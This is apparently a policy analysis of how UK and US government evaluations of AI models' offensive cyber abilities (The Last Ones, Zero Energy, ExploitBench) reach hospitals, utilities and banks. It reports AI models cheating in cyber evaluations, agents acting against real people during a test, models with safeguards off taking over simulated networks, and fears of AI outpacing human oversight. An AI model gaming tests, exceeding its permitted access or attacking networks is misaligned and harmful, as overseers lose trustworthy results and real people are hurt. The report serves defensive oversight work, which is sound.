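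The range tests whether a model can sustain a long attack, which shorter puzzles don't. A model may be able to crack a password and exploit a web server as separate tasks, but still lose track of the attack after six hours. To finish The Last Ones, it has to use what it found earlier and recover from its mistakes.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These results imply that Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps in its failed attempts. Even those attempts would worry a real company, since an intruder can do a lot of damage without reaching the last database.

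Because ten attempts is a small sample, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A defender can safely conclude that the model sometimes completes the attack, but shouldn't plan around the 30% figure.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulated network had no security staff watching it and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network.

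It advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who can access what, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for basic protection against common online threats. All of this is sensible advice that a security manager could have heard ten years earlier, but the information about its urgency was new.

The April report also covered Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system and is more relevant to a power station or waterworks. Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the range, so the test barely measured its ability to attack industrial equipment.

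Later results supported the warning. AISI received a newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model, and published its results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The new version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A utility that had read only the April report might still have believed that no model could finish Cooling Tower, the industrial attack. AISI published the new results promptly, but in a post about long-term trends, where a plant engineer would be unlikely to look for them.

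GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch, and then 3 in 10 in its May post. The difference is too small to matter to a defender. The fact that a second company reached this level within weeks matters much more, because hospitals could no longer rely on Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview.

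Readers also have to trust that the successes are genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has released tools that help testers look for cheating in transcripts, but a reader who sees only a score such as "3 of 10" can't repeat the check without the transcripts.

### Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 23 July 2026. It is the clearest example of findings that can reassure one reader and worry another.

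The Last Ones was one of the two main tests the institutes gave Kimi K3. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best of them succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, according to NIST.

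The other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real, recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The attacks range from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any instructions on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20.

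The institutes put the comparison first, and it would encourage a minister who wants to know whether China has caught up. The list of findings at the top includes Kimi K3's average of 17 steps but not its one complete attack, which appears further down. For a defender, the complete attack is arguably the most important result in the document, because Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model within days. A criminal doesn't need the best model if a free one sometimes succeeds, because they can run it again after each failure.

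The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the range. The institutes had switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models for the test, but they had little need to do so for Kimi K3.

The institutes called their findings preliminary. Their access to Kimi K3 limited them to a selection of tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones also has a deliberate route to its target, which a real network might not have. AISI has since tested newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a range with no planted route. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs with safeguards off.

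### What a network operator could act on

Suppose the security manager of a regional water company read the Kimi K3 assessment on the day it came out. She could reasonably assume that a thief with one employee's stolen password might soon have software that could continue the attack, even if the thief had little skill or patience. She would then have reason to separate the office network from the treatment plant's, remove shared administrator passwords, and make sure somebody responds to alerts at night.

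The ExploitBench results support faster browser updates. In the test, a model receives a patch and has to produce an attack on machines that haven't installed it, much as a criminal might after a patch is published. If the strongest models can turn about half of these patches into full attacks, a company that waits a month to update Chrome is taking a larger risk than it used to. Kimi K3's score of zero suggests that downloadable models could not yet do this in July, but that isn't a good reason to delay updates.

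She could not find anything specific to block. The assessment does not identify a flaw in her company's software, a suspicious address or a pattern of commands to look for in the logs. It also doesn't show where Kimi K3 usually got stuck. If most runs failed when the model tried to cross from one subnet to another, she would have good evidence for spending on network separation. If they failed because the model misread some software, she would learn almost nothing about her own defences. The average of 17 steps is consistent with either explanation.

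She also couldn't tell how much noise the model made. An attack that tries a thousand passwords in a minute is easy to spot, but a single login with the right password may look like ordinary work. The institutes have the transcripts, so they could presumably describe the noise in general terms. However, the ranges had no active defenders, and a model may behave differently when noise is penalized.

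A July 2026 case study from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to what an engineer needs. AISI's engineers used AI models to look for security mistakes in the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that one model, using less than £150 worth of tokens, found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. A security team can repeat the exercise on its own systems and use the cost figures to support a budget request. But because the case study is about AISI's own platform, no developer's secrets were at stake, and it is not a warning about any particular model.

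### How many tests become public

When NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, the centre had published four or five reports on named models, roughly one for every ten evaluations. Two covered joint tests with the British institute in late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Another covered DeepSeek's models, and a fourth covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The count is uncertain because CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and may not have published the results by the time of the announcement.

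The true share may be lower. NIST gave the figure, "more than 40 such evaluations", straight after describing CAISI's agreements with developers. If it meant only tests under those agreements, the reports on Chinese models don't count, which would leave only the two from 2024. The share may also be higher, because NIST did not define an evaluation. If it counted each round of testing separately, a single report could cover several of the 40.

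The British record is better. At least seven AISI publications have titles that name a model it tested, but none of these came out between December 2024 and April 2026, even though AISI was testing throughout. A looser count would add several publications whose titles name no model, including a November 2025 post about misalignment in three Claude models and a July 2026 comparison of open and closed models.

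| Institute | Reports with a US closed model in the title | Reports with a Chinese model in the title |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 6 | 1 |
| CAISI, including its time as the US AI Safety Institute | 2 | 5 |

The table counts the three joint reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3, once for each institute. The AISI count is a minimum because the list of AISI posts ends in October 2026, and the table includes only one later report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

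AISI and CAISI treat American models differently. Since CAISI got that name in June 2025, all five of its reports on particular models have been about Chinese ones. It has a mandate to assess foreign systems, and open weights make that easier. Confidentiality is probably part of the reason it hasn't published reports on American models, but AISI also depends on developers' cooperation and has published reports on several of the same companies' models.

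A White House instruction may also explain some of the gap. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). But that story dates from June 2026, and by then CAISI had gone about 18 months without a report devoted to an American model, so the instruction, if it existed, can't account for most of the gap.

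CAISI has nevertheless published cyber scores for American models, for comparison, in its reports on Chinese models. A defender can learn from an appendix on page 15 of its GLM-5.2 assessment that the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI disabled the American models' outer safeguards for these tests but left their built-in refusal training in place, so the scores could still understate the models' capabilities.

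The centre's output has since slowed. ABC News slightly overstated this when it reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, the centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is useful to other testers, but a hospital can't learn from it what any model can do.

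AISI could also have less to publish if it loses access to models. In September 2026, during the interruption that the White House later reversed, Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

### Are short summaries any use to defenders?

One objection to these publications is that they give defenders cause to worry without telling them what to do, and the Mythos Preview report supports this objection. Its advice would have been much the same if the model had completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts or in all ten, and AISI recommended Cyber Essentials for threats "whether those threats are AI assisted or not". The report gives an engineer who already follows that advice nothing new to install or switch off.

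Security managers often know what needs doing but can't get the money or the downtime to do it. They can show their board a government finding that software can sometimes carry out 20 hours of expert work on its own and take over a whole simulated network, which is a strong argument for acting. The finding can also change which work comes first, since replacing an old server may have seemed less urgent when only a skilled attacker could exploit it. Because AISI left out the commands the model used, the report doesn't spread the method.

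This is a good argument as far as it goes, but there is little evidence that it works in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* did pass on the Mythos Preview results, the caveats and the advice to security professionals, largely in AISI's words. The research organisation RAND also drew on the report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* to argue that future tests should include active defenders, which shows the report influencing the people who design tests. There is no public example of a hospital or utility that changed its budget because of one of these reports, though organisations rarely publish their reasons for buying security equipment.

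Summaries also suit some readers better than others. A finance director needs to know that the risk has gone up, and "3 of 10" with a short explanation is probably enough. The engineer who spends the money needs to know whether segmentation, monitoring or faster patching would have stopped the most attacks. The engineer can't learn that from a summary of the Mythos Preview tests, partly because AISI ran them on a network without active defences. In May, AISI said it was adding such defences to its ranges.

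AISI could also publish something between a bare score and a full transcript, such as how often a model set off a standard alarm or which type of barrier delayed it longest, without including any commands. Attackers would learn from this what to improve, but many of them can find that out by running the same model themselves, while most water companies have nobody with the time to try.

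## How UK results reach the NCSC and the organisations it advises

Few water companies have anyone to study AISI's reports, so they depend on the NCSC to turn test results into instructions. In the best public example, on 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, and the NCSC published advice for British organisations the same day. The NCSC had also helped prepare the test by helping to review the range's defences.

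### How AISI and the NCSC work together

A cyber range reveals little about real companies unless its defences resemble theirs. AISI knows how to test a model on a long attack, while the NCSC deals with attacks on British organisations and knows which protections they tend to have. Since April 2026 AISI has built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An NCSC analyst who has worked on a range also needs less explanation of its results, because she already knows which defences the model had to get past.

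The NCSC has also helped with AISI's own security. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test, and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made, with NCSC support, before it resumed most testing around the end of September. It restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. The pause probably disadvantaged defenders somewhat, because for about a month AISI was not running the tests whose results they would most want to know.

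The two organisations also published a joint post on AI for cyber defence on 30 March 2026. In October the Cabinet Office announced that the two were examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

Neither AISI nor the NCSC appears to have published rules for passing on test results. Outsiders don't know whether AISI has to report every worrying finding to the NCSC, how soon it has to do so, or whether NCSC staff see the transcripts. NCSC staff probably see more than the public does, given how closely they work with AISI on the ranges, but this is an inference.

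### From the Mythos test to company boards

In April 2026 a British test result reached company boards within days. AISI had just reported that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a whole simulated network. On 16 April the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyber attacks, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar appeal in a letter to the Financial Times.

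In the government's letter, the Technology Secretary and the Security Minister cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to the law firm Wiggin. The letter brought a specific test result to people who were unlikely to visit AISI's website.

The ministers' advice was much less specific. techUK told its members that the government wanted businesses to take the same steps they would take against traditional attacks. It wanted boards to use its code of practice on cyber governance, and companies to get certified under Cyber Essentials, follow NCSC guidance and join Early Warning, a free NCSC alert service. The ministers added that regulators would issue advice to the sectors they oversee.

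techUK's summary lost some precision. It described "frontier model capabilities" as doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously, but AISI's measure seems to have been narrower. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) describes it as the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself, with a doubling time that fell from eight months to under five by February. A finance director who read techUK's version could easily conclude that all of AI's capabilities were doubling every four months.

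If the length of the tasks doubles every eight months, it nearly triples in a year, and if it doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold. A hospital that reviews its cyber risks each January would be relying on a badly outdated assessment by autumn.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review how the network's protections fit together.

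The range is much harder to attack than The Last Ones. Zorz (2026) lists the range's main protections in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company in the range keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate "forests", which are groups of Windows accounts and computers with their own administrators. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection checks the computers for malicious programs.

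This time AISI also did not deliberately build a way into the network, so a model might have failed because the network was secure. Any model that succeeded had found a way in that the designers had not intended.

Each model started without a login, on a computer that could reach the company's network. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain, but gave it no directions for doing so. A hash is a scrambled version of a password. Windows will often accept this type of hash in place of the password, so whoever has it can control the domain's Windows machines.

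| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

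The models' methods surprised AISI too. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record is a little less certain, because it leaves out runs that did not finish. This uncertainty should not reassure defenders much, because an attacker can afford several attempts at these prices. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the company's threshold for the most dangerous cyber abilities.

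GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also useful evidence. An older model from the same company could not solve the range at all, so the range was not trivially easy. The failures also suggest that a security manager could be misled by a test of an older model.

### How far the result applies to a real company

AISI made several choices that helped the models. It switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. The network had automatic endpoint protection but no security operations centre, the team that watches for alarms and responds to them, and no person or other AI system reacted to the intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra had more than 15 hours to work in a typical run, and at a well-staffed bank somebody might have noticed and disconnected a machine in that time.

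Two technical compromises probably helped as well. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines. This omission matters because the test involves stealing a password hash. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The most important flaw was an accidental error in the router's configuration, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test therefore provides strong evidence about attacks on the inner network but weaker evidence about getting through the outer defences. However, real companies also misconfigure routers, and nobody told the models about this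 error.

Other differences may have made the range harder to attack than a typical company. Zero Energy was small, with no real users and no accumulated old equipment. In a hospital, by contrast, an attacker might find a forgotten server or an employee who would open a malicious attachment. Most organisations also rely on cloud services for logins and security, while Zero Energy ran entirely on its own machines. It is hard to guess whether that difference favours attackers or defenders.

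AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the models' performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Many criminals would probably use them that way at first, choosing the victim themselves and stepping in when the model got stuck, so the result does not cover a form of attack that defenders should expect.

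### What the NCSC told organisations to do

The NCSC wrote its own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, instead of just pointing readers to AISI's. The post, by Peter Haigh, is addressed to all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

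The NCSC would have found it difficult to publish on the same day without having the result in advance. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the NCSC could have known about those runs for up to two and a half weeks before publishing. It is unclear when AISI told the NCSC, or whether the NCSC privately warned anyone in that time.

The advice to reassess risk follows most directly from the test. A risk assessment usually combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. Many organisations have treated a long intrusion as unlikely because few people had the skill and their time was expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra did this kind of work at a median cost of $168. An assessment that relies on skilled attackers being scarce is therefore out of date, although a real attack would cost more because a criminal would also have to get around the model's safeguards and avoid being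 caught.

Patching within hours is the most demanding recommendation. Cyber Essentials, which the ministers recommended in their April letter, allows organisations 14 days to install serious security updates. An office can often meet the faster target by turning on automatic updates. A hospital may need a manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner, and a waterworks may have to interrupt a process. Both would need to isolate the machines they can't patch quickly.

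The ExploitBench results on browser patches support this recommendation's call for speed better than Zero Energy does. Zero Energy's systems lacked recent updates, but that doesn't show that the models got in because of the missing updates.

The test also gives only indirect support for reducing internet exposure, because of the router mistake. The advice is still sensible, because closing an unused remote login page removes one way in for human attackers and models alike, and a company can do this without knowing how GPT-6.2 Astra works.

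An NCSC official could have written all three recommendations from the scores alone, without seeing a transcript, so their publication does not show how much detail AISI passed on. AISI announced that models could break into a hardened network, and the NCSC added to that result by telling security managers which jobs to bring forward.

### Giving defenders the model itself

AISI and the NCSC have also helped government departments use advanced AI models to find weaknesses in their own software. The departments receive a tool and produce the findings themselves.

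The government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department, ran weekly sessions for a month with nine government organisations. The teams worked alongside specialists from AISI and the NCSC, using AI models to search code that the government had already published. Because the code was public, the teams could show it to AI companies with little extra review.

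GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them choose their own methods. One team used six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's work, and a person then checked every line. Another ran conventional scanning tools first, then asked models to work out how an attacker could combine the weaknesses found. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude.

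The pilot produced 407 findings and used £13,000 worth of tokens, about £32 per finding excluding staff time. The most serious weaknesses could have let an attacker bypass a login, expose data or run commands remotely. Some of the 407 were already known and had other protections around them. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and the case study reports no evidence that anyone had exploited any of them.

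One of the flaws was in the code behind an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and an automated process would run part of the comment as a command. The attacker might then have stolen secret access keys and altered the code. A department that receives a finding like this knows exactly what to repair. It could not have learned of the flaw from any of AISI's reports on Mythos Preview.

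In October the Cabinet Office said departments had found and fixed over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across two pilots. It gave no breakdown, but if the GC3 sessions were one of the two, the other produced most of the total. The summary at the top of the announcement left out the word "potential", although a finding may turn out to be harmless or already under control.

Sharing a tool avoids much of the secrecy that surrounds test results. The department owns the code and the list of flaws, so it doesn't need a developer's permission to act on them. It can also check whether each flaw is real. But it learns only about the systems it examines, so it still needs AISI's findings to know whether an unreleased model can run an attack from start to finish, and to plan for one that can.

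AISI's research also influenced how the teams worked, or at least matched what they saw. It had found that, with a well-designed process, many models close to the frontier scan code about as well as the best ones. This means that neither hospitals nor criminals need to wait for access to the newest model. The teams also learned that AI agents report possible flaws far faster than people can check them, and that each confirmed flaw still has to go through the normal repair process.

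GC3 plans a second phase with more departments, more models and private code. The public results so far cover government systems and leave out most utilities and banks. More money may widen the work. The November Budget allocated £500 million to AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

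### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI can also take its conclusions directly to the Prime Minister. On 29 November, its directors set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who question the Prime Minister, and the government published the letter that afternoon.

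Much of the letter concerned the control of AI in general. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces two passages on this. AISI told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter also covered cyber attacks. According to Woollacott, AISI said that the strongest models released since February were improving even faster than the five-month doubling time implied.

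AISI's letter was misreported even on this short route. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed to the letter the statement that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those are Burnham's own words, spoken just after he quoted AISI as calling it highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. The story made AISI seem more certain about this than it was.

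Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the numbers, and some of the increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. The reports are still useful to AISI as well as to ministers, because they could help it judge whether real attackers are doing what models do in its cyber ranges.

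The letter's effect on policy is hard to separate from the effect of a cyber attack a few days earlier. The attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline, and the Prime Minister's Office said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, which his office linked to the DWP attack. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement on keeping humans in control. These two steps are closer to the letter's main subject.

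The letter reached Burnham in about a day, but any new law or funding that follows from it will take time. A hospital might not notice any benefit until the next financial year.

### What hospitals, utilities and banks may get beyond public advice

Early Warning, which ministers recommended in April, is one of several ways the NCSC reaches organisations directly. It alerts members when the NCSC has information suggesting a compromise or a weakness on their networks. An alert can be far more specific than anything AISI publishes because it concerns a particular organisation's systems, but it usually starts from evidence about those systems rather than from a test of an AI model. A security manager might use AISI's result to decide how urgently to treat the next alert.

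The NCSC could also explain test results confidentially to people who run networks, through either of two schemes. In Industry 100, company staff work part-time at the NCSC, and in the Cyber League, industry experts discuss threats with its analysts. It is not publicly known whether the NCSC has used either scheme to discuss AISI's findings. Participants would have good reasons to keep such a briefing private, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none took place.

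Banks have at least had Parliament asking questions. The Treasury Committee wrote to the NCSC about advanced AI models on 25 June (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026), and the NCSC replied on 16 July (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). Parliament published both letters on 2 September, so anyone relying on the public copy waited almost seven weeks for the NCSC's answer. In late November the Bank of England also warned about risks from advanced AI models.

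The Bank already has a way to act on such warnings through its CBEST scheme, in which testers imitate real attackers and try to break into a financial institution's live systems. A bank could use a scenario based on Zero Energy to test whether its staff would notice an attack that runs for 15 hours, which AISI's range could not test. It is unclear whether the Bank has used AISI's results in this way.

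Regulators could bring the findings to hospitals and utilities through the rules for essential services. Many regulators already use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to judge how well an organisation manages its cyber risks. If the NCSC changed the framework because of an AISI result, organisations would have to take account of the change even if they never read AISI's reports. The promise of sector advice in April suggests that ministers wanted regulators involved, but it is uncertain how far regulators have relied on AISI's results since then.

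The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen these rules. It covers services such as health, energy and water, and would add data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, rather than the existing 72, and could face larger fines. Parliament had not passed the Bill by the end of November. Government services such as the DWP's might remain outside the new rules, because ministers had promised only an amendment requiring a review of whether to include them.

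In October the government announced it would explore changing parts of the Bill and the wider rules to deal with risks from AI, including systems that escape human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near-miss reports could be especially useful to AISI because they may show which defence stopped an attack.

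Both kinds of reporting would mainly send information from organisations to the authorities. A hospital would have 24 hours to report a serious attack, but the October and November announcements set no deadline for AISI or the NCSC to tell a hospital about a dangerous new model. The government could still add one. It has promised to work out the October measures with MPs, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, and plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

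## How US results reach cyber agencies and infrastructure operators

US test results usually pass through more organisations than British ones before they reach defenders. In Britain, AISI works closely with the NCSC, which publishes advice for the whole country. In the US, CAISI works with more than ten federal agencies, and one of them would have to warn the companies that run hospitals, pipelines and waterworks, often through an industry body. A standing taskforce supports CAISI's work with the agencies. Getting warnings from the agencies to the companies relies partly on councils that the government abolished and later replaced, and on a law that expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

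### The TRAINS Taskforce

The taskforce that CAISI chairs is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). CAISI set it up on 20 November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The founding members included CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), ten Energy Department laboratories, the Defense Department's digital and AI office and the National Institutes of Health. NIST gave it subjects including nuclear and biological security, cyber attacks and critical infrastructure.

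Besides reading reports, each member was supposed to lend specialists and equipment, help develop new tests, and join in risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. This makes sense because the relevant knowledge is spread across the government. For example, a physicist at a national laboratory can judge a model's answer about reactor fuel that a software tester at NIST may not be able to assess.

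Some TRAINS members also have their own links to industry. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which joined TRAINS (PNNL, 2024), analyses network data for a programme that sends threat warnings to electricity companies through their ISAC. That programme could presumably send a warning based on a CAISI test, if the rules allowed it.

TRAINS continued after the change of administration, and NIST reported in May 2026 that it was still growing. Its position has been less certain since June 2026, when an executive order called for a classified testing process but mentioned neither TRAINS nor CAISI.

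NIST's founding notice describes what members contribute but sets no rules on what CAISI must send them, how quickly, or whether they may pass it on. A CISA analyst who took part in a red-teaming exercise might need permission to share the results with colleagues who write alerts for utilities.

### CISA and Claude Mythos Preview

Being on the taskforce did not guarantee CISA access to an important model. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On 21 April, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that CISA did not have the model but other government agencies were already using it. JPMorganChase was one of Anthropic's launch partners, so at least one large bank got the model before CISA, which helps banks defend themselves.

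The Axios story describes only the first weeks of the release, so CISA may have gained access later. It could also have learned about the model from another agency without running it. For writing a general alert, a good test transcript would probably be more useful to CISA than access to the model. But without access, CISA would have had to rely on someone else's choice of tests, and could not, for example, have tested the model on the type of controller that water companies use to run their pumps.

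### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. The National Cyber Director's office (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

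NIST has a smaller role. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the order does not list NIST among the bodies the NSA consults about whether a model is covered. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI was told to take down its announcement of the May testing agreements soon after posting it, while the White House was working on the order.

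The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before they plan to give them to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public would get the model some time after the partners do, although news reports usually describe the 30 days as running up to public release.

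The order doesn't require anyone to tell operators what a test found. The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", a phrase that doesn't include operators. Government access is also subject to nondisclosure requirements, with no stated exception for urgent warnings. The order doesn't forbid warnings, and CISA can issue alerts under its existing powers. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a utility could not sue if it was never told about a relevant finding.

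Operators do get other kinds of help. The order requires CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Some operators might become trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. A rural hospital might well prefer a patch to a report about an AI model, since it can install the patch. But the hospital still wouldn't learn, for example, that an unreleased model can carry out a whole intrusion by itself, which it would need to know before deciding whether to pay for overnight monitoring.

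| Agency | Documented role | What it probably sees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Chairs TRAINS; has no named role in the order | Its own test results |
| NSA | Belongs to TRAINS; decides which models are covered | Results from the classified benchmark |
| CISA | Belongs to TRAINS; helps develop the benchmark; gives advice on which models are covered | At least some benchmark results |
| ONCD | Gives advice on which models are covered | Enough to give that advice |
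| Treasury | Helps develop the benchmark; leads on the clearinghouse | Software flaws reported to the clearinghouse |

The right-hand column is inferred from each agency's duties, which don't show whether the agency receives CAISI's transcripts or only a summary.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on 31 July, a day before the order's deadline, and explained it to invited companies on 4 August. It planned to share the details only with companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The identity of the trusted partners was also unclear.

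According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A downloadable model such as Kimi K3 would therefore fall outside it. This is a significant omission for defenders because criminals can download such models too. CAISI can still test these models, but usually only after their developers release them.

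Protect Democracy's freedom-of-information lawsuit also sought the documents identifying the trusted partners and the terms on which AI companies join the clearinghouse, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government released nothing, and The Information reported that it was still refusing to release the documents in early November. A water company therefore cannot use these records to find out whether another water company has early access to a model.

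The government says that the scheme is voluntary, and that the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified. There are reasonable arguments for keeping both secret. If they were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn what the NSA considers dangerous. However, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order does not classify the framework, and that policymakers had expected to read it. The government still cited classification in its October refusal.

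*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Open questions included which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI, whose access to American models the White House had already interrupted in September.

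Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the licensing argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. Conner concluded that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

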